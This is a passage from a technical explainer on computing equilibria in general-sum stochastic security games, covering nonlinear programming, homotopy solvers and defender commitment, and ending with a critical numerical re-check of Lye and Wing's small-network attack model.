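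The payoffs are general-sum, so the LP above does not apply. Eldosouky and colleagues use a method by Nowak and Raghavan that reduces the problem to a bimatrix game, a one-stage game with a separate payoff table for each player. Each row or column is a plan that names one action for every state. With two techniques and two keys for each, there are four states, so the station has 4⁴ = 256 plans and the eavesdropper has 2⁴ = 16.

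The station's table contains discounted totals, added up over all starting states. The eavesdropper's table contains only first-stage payoffs, which are enough because the eavesdropper cannot influence the next state and so does best by choosing the best immediate action in each state. The Lemke-Howson algorithm, a standard method for bimatrix games, finds an equilibrium over these plans. Adding up the probabilities of the plans that take a given action in a given state gives the probability of that action in a stationary strategy. The tables grow quickly, and with three techniques and three keys for each, they would have about 387 million rows and 19,683 columns.

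In the simulation, each player's basic reward is 5 or 10, depending on what the opponent does, and the two techniques cost 1 and 3 in power. The station also earns 5 for changing the key and 10 for changing the technique. The reported equilibrium gives the station a higher payoff than choosing among the four combinations at random. At a discount factor of 0.75, the gain is between 5% and about 40%, depending on the state. At discount factors above 0.95, it is between 20% and a little over 40%.

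But the published strategies don't fit these rewards. In the first state, they have the station change only the key with probability 0.66. Changing the technique would earn 5 more immediately, while any later gain from keeping the current one is worth less than 3.5. If the rewards for changing don't depend on the eavesdropper, the station should therefore change technique every time. Random choice earns an average of 6.25 a stage from these rewards, compared with 10 for always changing technique, so the rewards probably account for much of the reported gain.

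Another problem is that the solution lets the eavesdropper's strategy depend on the state, which includes the key in use. An eavesdropper who knew the state would not need to search for the key.

### Alternating control and other special structures

In a switching-control game, one player controls the transitions in each state, and that player can differ between states. Turn-based games, also called games of perfect information, are a special case in which only one player has a choice in each state. *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games* (2017) lists both among the classes known to have rational values when their data are rational.

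In a turn-based game, only one player moves in each state and has no need to randomise, so there are optimal strategies that assign one action to each state. Once those actions are fixed, the values solve linear equations with rational coefficients.

Even when a game's value is rational, a single LP of manageable size may not be able to find it. In the attacker's states, the value is the largest of several numbers, so a program would minimise v subject to constraints of the form v ≥ …. In the defender's states it is the smallest, so the program would maximise v subject to v ≤ …. A single linear objective cannot in general do both, because the values are linked. Switching-control games can be solved by a sequence of LPs. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) instead uses repeated policy improvement for turn-based games with average payoffs, which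 takes polynomial time if the number of random positions is fixed.

Two other classes on the list are easy to solve, for different reasons. In one, the payoff is the sum of a state term and an action term, R = c(s) + ρ(i, j), and the next state depends only on the actions. The states' tables then differ only by the constant c(s). If w is the value of the single table with entries ρ(i, j) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | i, j)c(s′), the value of state s is c(s) + w/(1 − γ), so one matrix-game LP solves the whole game.

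In the other class, both the payoffs and the transition probabilities are sums of a term for the attacker's action and a term for the defender's. Each player's best action in a state therefore doesn't depend on what the opponent does there, so neither player has to randomise. But such a game can't represent a scan that is useful only against an attacker who is exfiltrating data, and interactions of that kind are the usual reason for modelling network security as a game.

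### From turn-based games to semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program requires a matrix whose entries are linear in the unknowns to be positive semidefinite. For a matrix with rows (u, t) and (t, w), this means u and w are non-negative and t² ≤ uw. Such constraints are convex but can have curved boundaries, so solutions can be irrational. For example, when u = 1 and w = 2, the largest allowed t is √2.

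Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra show in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming* how to translate any turn-based stochastic game with average payoffs into questions about whether semidefinite programs have solutions. They start from earlier work that reduces such games to simpler ones, in which the attacker only wants to reach a winning state and every chance event is a fair coin toss. The task is then to decide whether the attacker can win from a given state with probability at least 1/2.

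The answer is yes exactly if one can assign a number to each state so that the given state has at least 1/2, the winning state has at most 1, the losing state has 0, and the other numbers satisfy these rules:

- In an attacker's state, the number is at most the largest number among the possible next states.
- In a defender's state, it is at most the smallest.
- In a chance state, it is at most the average of the two.

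The rule for the attacker's states is not convex. If x may be at most the larger of y and z, then (x, y, z) can be (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1), but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1/2, 1/2).

The solution is to replace each number x by X = Bˣ for a very large B. The largest of several powers of B is then nearly equal to their sum, so the attacker's rule becomes roughly X ≤ Y + Z, which is linear. The rule for averages becomes X² ≤ YZ, which is the two-by-two condition above. The defender's rule remains a set of simple inequalities.

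The coefficients must be so large that writing them out would take exponential space, but a semidefinite program can describe huge numbers with few constraints. For example, if the first of ten variables must be at least 2² and each later one at least the square of the one before, the last must be at least 2¹⁰²⁴. Bodirsky and colleagues use semidefinite duality to define the coefficients in this compact way, so the translation takes polynomial time. *A Convex Programming-based Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2016) gave an earlier method that also used convex programming, but with constraints that could be exponentially long.

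The result is of more theoretical than practical use to a defender. It covers only games in which the players take turns, and a solver that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic could not handle numbers of this size. Bodirsky and colleagues also note that semidefinite feasibility is not known to be solvable in polynomial time.

### Gradient dominance instead of convexity

Policy-gradient methods, which are common in machine learning, adjust a strategy's probabilities in small steps in whichever direction improves the payoff fastest. Without convexity, such a method could stop at a poor strategy. MDPs have a weaker property that prevents this, called gradient dominance. For a player maximising J(p), it means that there is a constant K such that

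J(best) − J(p) ≤ K × max over p′ of ∇J(p) · (p′ − p).

The right side is K times the largest improvement that the slope at p predicts. If the slope predicts no improvement in any direction, the right side is zero and p is optimal.

The constant K is finite only if the starting states give the player enough experience of the whole game. Against the always-idle defender, the attacker's payoff from Clean is 20ea/(2 + a). When a and e are both 0, the slope is zero in every direction, although always attacking and exfiltrating would earn 6.67. The attacker must both get in and exfiltrate to earn anything, so increasing only a or only e leaves the payoff at 0. If half of the games start in Foothold instead, where the payoff is 20e, exfiltrating more often immediately raises the payoff. Once e is above 0, attacking more often raises it too.

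In a zero-sum stochastic game, once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces an MDP, so gradient dominance holds for each player separately. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) credits Daskalakis and colleagues with using this property to analyse games in which both players learn.

Learning is harder when both players learn at once, because each is responding to a strategy that keeps changing, and the two strategies can circle around the equilibrium. In a matrix game, averaging each player's strategies over time deals with the circling. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that, for one standard learning rule, the averages approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T after T rounds. Cutting the error by a factor of ten therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds.

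Averaging strategies is less reliable in games with several states. The defender who blocked half the time and scanned half the time averaged two strategies and did worse than with either. Researchers have therefore sought methods whose latest strategies converge without averaging. One approach is regularisation, which adds a small bonus for randomness to each player's payoff. The bonus discourages sudden switches between actions and makes the equilibrium unique, but it also moves the equilibrium slightly, so the method has to reduce the bonus during learning.

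## General-sum games as a nonlinear program

Shapley's recursion needs a single value for each state's payoff table, which a general-sum table may not have. Suppose an attacker has broken into a network and can either linger, collecting data slowly, or grab whatever is within reach. The defender can either patch the hole quietly or disconnect the network. Each cell lists the attacker's payoff first, then the defender's.

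| | Patch | Disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Linger | 2, −1 | 0, −3 |
| Grab | 1, −6 | 1, −4 |

Lingering and patching are best responses to each other, as are grabbing and disconnecting. An attacker who expects to lose access soon takes what is there, and a defender who expects a grab cuts the connection. In a third equilibrium, each player picks each action with probability 1/2, giving expected payoffs of 1 for the attacker and −3.5 for the defender.

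The recursion would have to choose one of these equilibria for every table in every round. A fixed rule, such as always taking the one best for the defender, settles the choice but doesn't guarantee convergence. Shapley's proof of convergence requires that a table's value never change by more than its cells do. Suppose the attacker's payoff in the top left cell includes a guess about later stages, and the latest guess lowers it from 1.01 to 0.99. Lingering is then no longer a best response to patching, and the only equilibrium left is to grab and disconnect. A change of 0.02 in one cell therefore lowers the defender's value from −1 to −4.

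Jumps like this happen because two actions can give the attacker almost the same payoff but give the defender very different ones. In a zero-sum game, actions that give the attacker equal payoffs also cause the defender equal losses.

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, constructed general-sum games in which the existing variants of the recursion cannot find a stationary equilibrium. They proved that in some of these games the recursion instead finds a "cyclic" equilibrium, in which the players rotate through a list of strategies. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) points out that the contraction can fail even when all players want the same thing. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested a learning version of the recursion on two small grid games.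 It always converged in the game whose equilibria all gave the same values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three different sets of equilibrium values.

Backward induction still works if the game has a known last stage, because the method doesn't need to converge. But the analyst has to pick an equilibrium at every stage, and different picks can lead to very different strategies.

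### Fink's existence proof

A stationary equilibrium exists even when the recursion cannot find it. The proof by Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, keeps the part of Shapley's argument that survives. It has four steps:

1. Fix a stationary strategy for every player, so that each one faces an MDP. The one-player recursion does contract, so each player has exactly one set of best-response values.
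2. These values change continuously as the fixed strategies change.
3. For each player, collect all the strategies that achieve the best-response values. In any one state, with the later values held fixed, the expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. A mixture of two best choices is therefore also a best choice, and the collection is convex.
4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers rules that assign a convex set of points to each point. Under conditions that Fink checks, some point belongs to its own assigned set. Here that point is a combination of strategies in which each one is a best response to the others.

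Averaging two plans can give a worse result than either, as it did for the defender who blocked half the time and scanned the other half. This doesn't affect the third step, because in each state, two best responses to the same opponent have equal values, and any mixture of them has that value too.

Fink's proof allows each player a different discount factor. It also covers players restricted to a closed convex set of mixed strategies, such as a defender whose security policy requires a scan at least 10% of the time. But the proof gives no method for finding the fixed point.

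### Deriving the program

In *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games* (1991), Filar, Schultz and colleagues turned the search for equilibria into an optimisation problem, extending an idea that Mangasarian and Stone used in 1964 for one-stage games. The variables are both players' strategies, σ = (σ¹, σ²), and a stated value uᵏ(s) for each player k in each state s.

Write Rᵏ(s, σ) for player k's expected payoff in state s under these strategies, and P(s′ | s, σ) for the resulting transition probability. The player's shortfall in state s is the stated value minus what the strategies deliver:

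uᵏ(s) − Rᵏ(s, σ) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, σ) uᵏ(s′).

Making every shortfall zero is not enough to find an equilibrium. *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Prasad and Bhatnagar, 2015) shows that any pair of strategies gives zero shortfalls if the stated values are the payoffs it produces. For example, if both players in the two-state game choose every action with probability 1/2, the attacker's payoffs are 12/11 from Clean and 64/11 from Foothold. Using those numbers as the attacker's values and their negatives as the defender's makes all four shortfalls zero, although both players could do better.

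The program therefore also requires that no action beats the stated value. Let (a, σ) mean that player k takes action a with certainty while the opponent keeps to σ. The full program is:

minimise Σₖ Σₛ [ uᵏ(s) − Rᵏ(s, σ) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, σ) uᵏ(s′) ],

subject to uᵏ(s) ≥ Rᵏ(s, a, σ) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, σ) uᵏ(s′) for every player k, state s and action a,

where each player's probabilities in each state are non-negative and add up to 1.

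For the two-state game, the nonlinear program has four values, eight probabilities and eight constraints on actions. Filar and colleagues state the general program for any finite number of players, and Lye and Wing used the two-player version for their small network.

#### Why the minimum is zero exactly at an equilibrium

In each state, a player has one constraint for each action. Multiplying each constraint by the probability that the player takes that action, and adding the results, shows that the shortfall in that state is at least zero. The objective is a sum of shortfalls, so it can never be negative.

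Suppose σ is an equilibrium, and let u be the players' payoffs from it. Each player is solving an MDP optimally, so no action gives a player more than their value in u, and the constraints hold. The objective is zero because the values in u are exactly the payoffs from σ.

Suppose that the constraints hold and the objective is zero. Every shortfall is then zero, because none can be negative. Each uᵏ therefore satisfies the equations for the payoffs of σ, which have only one solution, so uᵏ is player k's payoff under σ. If player k switches to any other strategy, the constraints imply that the stage payoff plus γ times uᵏ at the next state is, on average, at most uᵏ at the current state. Applying this at every stage shows that the new strategy's total discounted payoff is at most uᵏ. Neither player can gain by switching, so σ is an equilibrium. By Fink's theorem an equilibrium always exists,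 so the minimum of the program is always zero.

An objective value g close to zero is also useful, because no player can gain more than g/(1 − γ) by switching strategy. Each shortfall is at most g, so the discounted shortfalls add up to at most g/(1 − γ) over the whole game. Filar and colleagues give a similar program for games judged by their long-run average payoff, but a small objective in that program doesn't imply that the strategies are close to an equilibrium. Such games may not even have a stationary equilibrium.

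### The program on the two-state game

The program covers zero-sum games as a special case, so we can test it on the two-state game. Suppose again that both players choose every action with probability 1/2. The smallest stated values that satisfy the constraints are what each player could get with a best response.

Against this defender, the attacker does best by waiting in Clean and exfiltrating in Foothold. The value of Clean satisfies C = 1 + C/2, so C = 2. The value of Foothold satisfies F = 5 + (2 + F)/4, so F = 22/3. Against this attacker, the defender does best by idling in Clean and scanning in Foothold, which holds the expected losses to 4/7 and 20/7, the negatives of the defender's stated values.

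| Player and state | Stated value | What each action earns | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, Clean | 2 | Attack 7/6; Wait 2 | 5/12 |
| Attacker, Foothold | 22/3 | Exfiltrate 22/3; Hide 17/3 | 5/6 |
| Defender, Clean | −4/7 | Block −11/14; Idle −4/7 | 3/28 |
| Defender, Foothold | −20/7 | Scan −20/7; Idle −45/7 | 25/14 |

Each shortfall is the stated value minus the average of the two actions' payoffs, because the player uses each action half the time. The shortfalls add up to 22/7, or about 3.14. More than half of this total comes from the defender scanning too rarely in Foothold.

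With γ = 1/2, the bound implies that neither player can gain more than 44/7, or about 6.3. The largest possible gain is 2.96, less than half the bound, which the defender would get by cutting the expected loss at Foothold from 5.82 to 2.86.

At the equilibrium, the attacker's stated values are 1 and 5 and the defender's are −1 and −5. Every action in every state earns exactly the stated value, so all the shortfalls are zero.

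### A solver can stop in the wrong place

The program multiplies unknown values by unknown probabilities, so it is not convex. A solver that lowers the objective at each step can therefore stop at a local minimum, where no small change lowers it further, even though the objective is still above zero.

For example, suppose that the lingering attacker earns 1/2 instead of 2 when the defender patches, and treat the table as a complete one-stage game. Grabbing is then better for the attacker whatever the defender does, and the only equilibrium is for the attacker to grab and the defender to disconnect.

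Consider instead an attacker who grabs half the time and a defender who always patches. The defender has an expected loss of 3.5 from either action, so the defender's shortfall is zero. The attacker earns 3/4 on average but could earn 1 by always grabbing, so the objective is 1/4. A solver has three ways to move from here:

- If the attacker grabs more often, patching becomes the wrong choice for the defender. For each extra percentage point of grabbing, the attacker's shortfall falls by 0.005 but the defender's rises by 0.04.
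- If the attacker grabs less often, the attacker's shortfall rises.
- If the defender sometimes disconnects, lingering becomes an even worse mistake, and the attacker's shortfall rises again.

Combinations of these small changes don't help either. Small downhill steps from the natural starting point, where both players choose at random, lead to this trap. They lead to the equilibrium from a start where the attacker grabs and the defender disconnects 90% of the time.

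Only the objective's value of 1/4 shows that these strategies are not an equilibrium. The defender in the trap is playing a best response, and the solver may report that it has converged. A paper that publishes strategies from such a program should therefore also publish the objective's final value.

Prasad and Bhatnagar ran into several of these difficulties. Their test problem, in which two agents collect two objects on a four-by-four grid, already has 9,632 variables and 16,676 constraints. Steepest descent fails because it runs into the constraints and gets stuck there. They also tried alternating between improving the values with the strategies fixed and improving the strategies with the values fixed. Each step is then a set of linear programs, but this method failed too.

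A method that keeps away from the edges of the permitted region did better, reducing the objective from about 102 to nearly zero in 278 steps. However, Prasad and Bhatnagar show that this method is guaranteed only to reach a point that meets the usual conditions for a local minimum, and such a point need not be an equilibrium. They give an extra condition that would rule out false solutions, but it depends on the point the solver reaches, so an analyst can't easily check it in advance.

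### Restarts, Lemke-Howson and homotopy

The simplest remedy is to run the solver from many random starting points and keep the result with the lowest objective. A result with an objective of zero is an equilibrium, however the solver reached it. If no run reaches zero, the search has failed, since an equilibrium always exists. Restarts can also find several equilibria, but they can't show that there are no others.

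#### Following a path through one stage

For a single stage with two players, the Lemke-Howson algorithm avoids local minima. In an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response. The algorithm drops this requirement for one chosen action and follows a path along which all the others still meet it, until the chosen action meets it too.

In the table with the payoff of 1/2, suppose the algorithm drops the requirement for lingering. The path then goes through these points:

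| Attacker | Defender | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Always lingers | Always patches | 1/2 |
| Grabs half the time | Always patches | 1/4 |
| Grabs half the time | Always disconnects | 1/2 |
| Always grabs | Always disconnects | 0 |

The algorithm passes through the second point, which is the trap, because it follows the equilibrium conditions and can let the objective rise temporarily. With the original payoff of 2, the same procedure stops immediately at lingering and patching. If it drops the requirement for grabbing instead, it reaches grabbing and disconnecting.

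A table with rational payoffs has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, which Lemke-Howson can calculate exactly in finitely many steps. Herings and Peeters (2000) explain in *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games* that this doesn't carry over to stochastic games. Their equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, as they are in the two-state game when the exploit always works. An analyst could use Lemke-Howson on each state's table within a recursion, but would face the problems of choice and convergence again.

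#### From a simple game to the real one

Homotopy methods solve the whole stochastic game by following a path. They start with an easier problem whose solution is known, gradually change it into the real one, and track the solution as it changes. Herings and Peeters developed the first such method for stochastic games that is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in almost all cases.

Their method starts from a prior, which is a guess about how each player will act. For each t from 0 to 1, each player believes that at every stage the opponent follows the prior with probability 1 − t and the opponent's current strategy with probability t. At t = 0, each player solves an MDP against the prior. At t = 1, the beliefs are correct, so the strategies form an equilibrium of the original game.

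In the table with the trap, suppose the prior gives the attacker a 70% chance of lingering. The attacker grabs from the start, since grabbing is always better. The defender begins by patching. Its estimate of the chance of a grab is 0.3(1 − t) + t, which reaches 1/2 at t = 2/7. The defender then switches to disconnecting, and the path ends at the equilibrium.

In almost all games, exactly one path leads from the starting point to an equilibrium, and separate paths join any other equilibria in pairs. Almost all games therefore have an odd number of stationary equilibria. The original table has three equilibria and the modified one has one.

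Dang, Herings and Li (2022), in *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, developed a version that works for every finite discounted game and can start from any strategies. It adds a logarithmic term to the payoffs that keeps every probability above zero until the end, which makes the path smooth. They compared it with PATH, a widely used solver for equilibrium conditions, on randomly generated games:

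| | Two-player games | Five-player games |
|---|---|---|
| PATH failed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Homotopy failed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PATH's time when it succeeded | 0.3 to 2.4 seconds | 11 to 41 seconds |
| Homotopy's time | 4 to 23 seconds | 24 to 68 seconds |

For a two-player security game, it therefore makes sense to try the fast solver first and use the homotopy if it fails. These were random games, however, whereas a network model has a more regular structure, with many impossible transitions and similar machines.

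Analysts can use sGameSolver, a free Python package that includes two such methods. One starts with players who choose completely at random and gradually makes their choices more precise. The documentation describes this as the more robust option and shows it solving a random game with 64 states, two players and four actions per player in 15 seconds. The other is the method from *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure*, which adds a logarithmic term to Herings and Peeters's approach and can search for several equilibria. Even when a path is guaranteed to lead to an equilibrium, it can still be very long. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) proves that finding the equilibrium at the end of the original tracing path is extremely hard in the worst case, even with two players and one stage.

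### Which equilibrium should a defender use?

In a general-sum game, unlike a zero-sum one, the defender can't safely use a strategy from one equilibrium without knowing which equilibrium the attacker expects. With the original table, the defender may patch, following one equilibrium, while the attacker grabs, following another. The defender then loses 6, more than in any of the three equilibria.

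A homotopy method returns one equilibrium, which depends on the starting point. Herings and Peeters's method selects lingering and patching if the players' priors give a 70% chance that the attacker will linger and the defender will patch, but grabbing and disconnecting if each chance is 30%. Choosing a defence this way is reasonable if the prior comes from evidence, such as records of how intruders have behaved on similar networks, but not if it is only a convenient default.

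The path also does not necessarily lead to a good equilibrium. In one of Dang and colleagues' examples, the players could settle on a pair of actions that gives each of them a payoff of 1 whenever the game is in its main state. But from the reported starting point, the method finds an equilibrium that gives both players a payoff of 0.

A defender who has found several equilibria can test each recommended defence against the attacker's strategy from every one of them. In the original table:

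| Defence | Attacker lingers | Attacker chooses at random | Attacker grabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always patch | −1 | −3.5 | −6 |
| Choose at random | −2 | −3.5 | −5 |
| Always disconnect | −3 | −3.5 | −4 |

A cautious defender would disconnect, since this limits the loss to 4. To find such a defence in a stochastic game, the analyst can ignore the attacker's payoffs and solve the zero-sum game in which the attacker wants only to harm the defender. Shapley's recursion solves that game, and the resulting limit on the defender's loss holds whatever the attacker's actual payoffs are. However, a defender who disconnects gives up the chance of losing only 1 to an attacker who would have lingered.

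#### Committing to a defence

A defender can also avoid the choice by committing to a strategy that the attacker can observe, as in a Stackelberg game. This removes any uncertainty about which equilibrium the other side expects. If the defender in the original table commits to patching, the attacker's best response is to linger, and the defender loses only 1.

A defender who can commit to a strategy can do better than in any equilibrium without commitment. Suppose the defender loses 1 by monitoring a server. If the attacker attacks an unmonitored server, the defender loses 6 and the attacker gains 4. If the server is monitored, an attack does no damage and the attacker loses 4. In the equilibrium without commitment, the defender monitors half the time, the attacker attacks with probability 1/6, and the defender's expected loss is 1. The attacker can't stay away completely in equilibrium,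 because the defender would then stop monitoring and attacking would become profitable.

If the defender instead commits to monitoring slightly more than half the time, attacking has a negative expected payoff, so the attacker stays away and the defender loses only a little over 0.5. Once the attacker has gone, the defender would do even better by not monitoring, so the commitment has to be one that the defender can't quietly abandon, such as an automated schedule.

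In any general-sum game, the defender could commit to the strategy from any chosen equilibrium, and the attacker's equilibrium strategy would still be a best response. The best commitment is therefore at least as good for the defender as the best stationary equilibrium, provided that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers. In the monitoring example, the defender ensures this by monitoring slightly more often than the rate at which the attacker is indifferent. In a zero-sum game, commitment neither helps nor hurts the defender, because the minimax strategy is already the best one against an attacker who responds as well as possible.

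For a single table, the defender can easily find the best commitment by solving one linear program for each attacking action. Each program finds the best mixture for which that action is the attacker's best response, and the defender chooses the best of these mixtures. In a stochastic game, the attacker's response is a plan for every state, and the conditions that make it a best response again contain products of probabilities and unknown values. The problem is therefore not convex in general, although finding the attacker's best response to any given commitment only requires solving an MDP.

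The defender also has to know the attacker's payoffs. Suppose a successful attack on the monitored server is really worth 5 to the attacker. Monitoring 51% of the time then no longer deters the attacker, and the defender's expected loss is 3.45 if the attacker always attacks. Monitoring 60% of the time would still deter this attacker, with an expected loss of 0.6. That is 0.09 more than the defender would lose if 51% monitoring worked as a deterrent, but it gives a margin for error and is still less than the loss of 1 without commitment.

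## Lye and Wing's model of a small network

Lye and Wing applied the nonlinear program to an attack on a local network with three machines. They published their inputs as well as the resulting strategies and values, so readers can check parts of the solution by hand.

### Four billion states and the eighteen that matter

The network has a public web server, a private file server and a private workstation, behind a router and a firewall. The model treats the rest of the internet as one computer, which can reach only the web server directly.

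For each machine, the state records which of six programs are running, whether an account is compromised, and whether data has been corrupted or stolen. The programs include two malicious ones, a virus and a "sniffer" that collects passwords as they cross the network. The state also records the traffic on each of four links as zero, one third, two thirds or full. This gives (63 × 2 × 2)³ × 4⁴ combinations, or about 4.1 billion.

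The figure of 63 counts every non-empty set of six programs, so the total omits some states that the model uses. Two machines run no programs when the network is shut down, and two other states include a seventh program, a sniffer detector. The omissions do not affect the results because Lye and Wing picked by hand the 18 states that occur in three attack scenarios.

| Attacker's goal | Steps, with probability of success and payoff in minutes |
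|---|---|
| Deface the website | Attack the web service (1; 10), break in (0.5; 0), deface the site (1; 99) |
| Shut down the network | From a web server with a sniffer, run a virus (1; 30), traffic reaches full load (0.8; 30), network stops (0.8; 30) |
| Steal data | Attack the file-transfer service (1; 10), break in (0.5; 0), install a sniffer (0.5; 10), crack the workstation's password (0.9; 50), copy the data (1; 999) |

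Lye and Wing set the probabilities by intuition. They measured payoffs in minutes of recovery work, based partly on a network manager's estimate that restarting a crashed service takes 10 or 15 minutes. They gave theft a very high payoff of 999 minutes because recovery work cannot undo it.

The administrator can remove a compromised account and restart the service at a cost of 10, remove a sniffer for 20, or restore a defaced website for 99. If traffic is unusual, the administrator may also install a sniffer detector, which costs 10 and works half the time. The model gives each player three actions in every state, adding copies of "do nothing" where a player has fewer real choices.

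In two places, the model leaves a decision or a lack of information implicit. In the virus scenario, a 0.2 chance that the network gets no worse represents the administrator noticing the problem, so the model treats a player's response as chance. When the administrator can't see that an account is compromised, the model gives them no action to take in that state.

### The published equilibrium

With 18 states and three actions per player, the nonlinear program has 36 unknown values and 108 unknown probabilities. It took about 45 minutes to run in MATLAB, a package for numerical computing, on a 600 MHz Pentium III. The 2002 report discusses the one equilibrium that this produced. Some of its rows are:

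| State | Attacker's strategy | Administrator's strategy | Attacker's value | Administrator's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Attack web service 1.00 | No real choice | 210.2 | −206.8 |
| Web server hacked | Deface site 0.33; install sniffer 0.10; do nothing 0.57 | Remove account 0.67; install detector 0.19; do nothing 0.14 | 197.4 | −206.4 |
| Web server with sniffer | Crack file server's password 0.50; crack workstation's password 0.50 | No real choice | 716.3 | −715.1 |
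| Workstation hacked | Copy data 1.00 | No real choice | 1065.5 | −1049.2 |
| Network shut down | No real choice | No real choice | 80.4 | −80.0 |

For the hacked web server, Lye and Wing leave out the attacker's most likely action, "do nothing", and rescale the other probabilities. The rescaled probabilities are 0.77 for defacing the site and 0.23 for installing a sniffer. They explain that a sniffer could lead to the valuable data but gives the administrator time to intervene, so the attacker does better to deface the site and leave.

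Lye and Wing print the administrator's rescaled probabilities as 0.88 for removing the account and 0.22 for installing a detector, which add up to 1.10. The correct figures are 0.67/0.86 and 0.19/0.86, or about 0.78 and 0.22, so 0.88 is probably a misprint for 0.78.

#### Rows that carry no advice

Each player has one row of probabilities per state, which makes 36 rows. In 16 of them, the three probabilities are equal or nearly equal. This does not imply that an administrator should act unpredictably. In normal operation, for example, all three of the administrator's actions are "do nothing", so the solver can return any probabilities. The administrator's probabilities for the hacked workstation are 0.31, 0.32 and 0.37, and the differences between them are not meaningful either.

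The even split between cracking the file server's password and the workstation's is also arbitrary, because an attacker who always chose the workstation would do equally well. Zhang, Jiang and Wu (2015), in *Modelling and Analysis of Network Security*, found that the file server and workstation versions of three states are equivalent, which leaves 15 distinct states.

Lye and Wing chose a general-sum model partly because it can have several equilibria, each of which might reveal another good attack strategy. A zero-sum version would have a unique value but could also have several equilibria, although Lye and Wing state that it would always have only one.

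### Can the solution be verified?

To verify an equilibrium, a reader needs the discount factor β and either the objective's final value or enough data to recalculate it. Lye and Wing give neither number. A reader can still work out β from the published values at states where the players' actions are certain, because the value of such a state is its immediate payoff plus β times the average value of the next state.

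With the payoffs and probabilities printed in the report's diagrams, three states give three different answers:

- Sniffer detected on the web server: the administrator removes it at a cost of 20, and the network returns to normal. From −185.4 = −20 − 206.8β, β is 0.80.
- Workstation hacked: the attacker copies the data for 999, and the next state is worth 94.4. From 1065.5 = 999 + 94.4β, β is 0.70.
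- Normal operation: the attacker gains 10 by attacking the web service, and the next state is worth 202.2. From 210.2 = 10 + 202.2β, β is 0.99.

A game has only one discount factor, so the printed inputs can't all be the ones that produced the results.

The most likely discount factor is 0.8. If the payoff for the theft is 990 instead of 999, this factor reproduces both players' published values for the hacked workstation. The attacker's is 990 + 0.8 × 94.4 = 1065.5, and the administrator's is −990 − 0.8 × 74.0 = −1049.2. Zhang and colleagues reprint part of the transition table for normal operation, in which an attack on the web service leads to the next step with probability 1/3, not 1. If the remaining 2/3 is spread evenly over the other 17 states, the calculation again gives both published values, 210.2 and −206.8.

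#### Random jumps between states

The report describes this kind of spreading only for a normal network in which neither player acts. The network then usually stays as it is but has a small chance of moving to any other state. The published values suggest that the program used similar jumps much more widely. When the network is shut down, for example, a 0.9 chance of staying in that state and a 0.1 chance of jumping to a random other one gives

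0.8 × (0.9 × 80.4 + 0.1 × 281.5) = 80.4,

where 281.5 is the attacker's average value in the other 17 states. The same jumps give the administrator's −80.0. Spreading the leftover probability also gives both players' values when the file-transfer service is under attack. When the web service is under attack, it gives the attacker's value but misses the administrator's by 10.

If this reconstruction is right, an attack on the web service has about a 4% chance of taking the attacker directly to a hacked workstation, without breaking into the web server, installing a sniffer or cracking a password. Direct jumps to the three most valuable states then account for about 89 of the 210 minutes in the value of normal operation. These jumps skip the steps of an attack that a stochastic game is supposed to represent.

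The published values for the virus scenario also conflict with Lye and Wing's advice to remove the virus when it first slows the network. In their diagram, removal gives the administrator a payoff of at most −30 and returns the network to normal. With β = 0.8, the administrator's value would then be at most −30 − 0.8 × 206.8 = −195.4, but the published value is −106.1. That value fits a network in which the virus keeps spreading with probability 0.8 and neither player receives any payoff. So in this model, an administrator minimising losses would leave the virus alone.

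The published value for the web server with a sniffer does not fit the printed inputs either. Cracking a password earns the attacker a reward of 50 and leads with probability 0.9 to a state worth 1065.5 to the attacker. Even if a failed attempt were worth nothing, the value should be at least 50 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 1065.5 = 817, above the published 716.3. The solver may have used other inputs here too, or stopped before reaching an equilibrium.

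### How 999 minutes shapes the results

The two most valuable states for the attacker are the hacked file server and the hacked workstation, where the data is one step away. The web server with a sniffer is third, two steps away. This ranking follows almost directly from the payoff Lye and Wing assigned to theft, though they present the ranking as a finding about which states are most dangerous. The theft payoff makes up 94% of the value of the hacked workstation.

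Normal operation ranks fourth. It is also the fourth-worst state for the administrator, slightly worse than a hacked web server and much worse than a network that has shut down, because a state's value counts only future losses. A healthy network still has data to lose, while a shut-down network seems to incur no further cost for being out of service. Lye and Wing describe the administrator's values as the expected time needed to bring the network back to normal. This description does not fit normal operation, because it implies that a network already in that state needs about 207 minutes of work to return to it.

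The figure of 999 also affects which attack looks most attractive. Suppose an attacker has broken into the web server and the administrator does nothing. Using the printed probabilities, a discount factor of 0.8, and counting only the payoffs along each route, defacing the website is worth 99. If the data is worth D, installing a sniffer and going on to steal it is worth

10 + 0.8 × 0.5 × (50 + 0.8 × 0.9 × D) = 30 + 0.288D.

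This is 318 when D is 999, but the two routes are equally good when D is about 240. A modeller who valued the data at three hours of work would therefore expect this attacker to deface the website, while one who valued it at five hours would expect a theft. The method does not help the modeller choose between these values.

### The authors' own limits and the journal version

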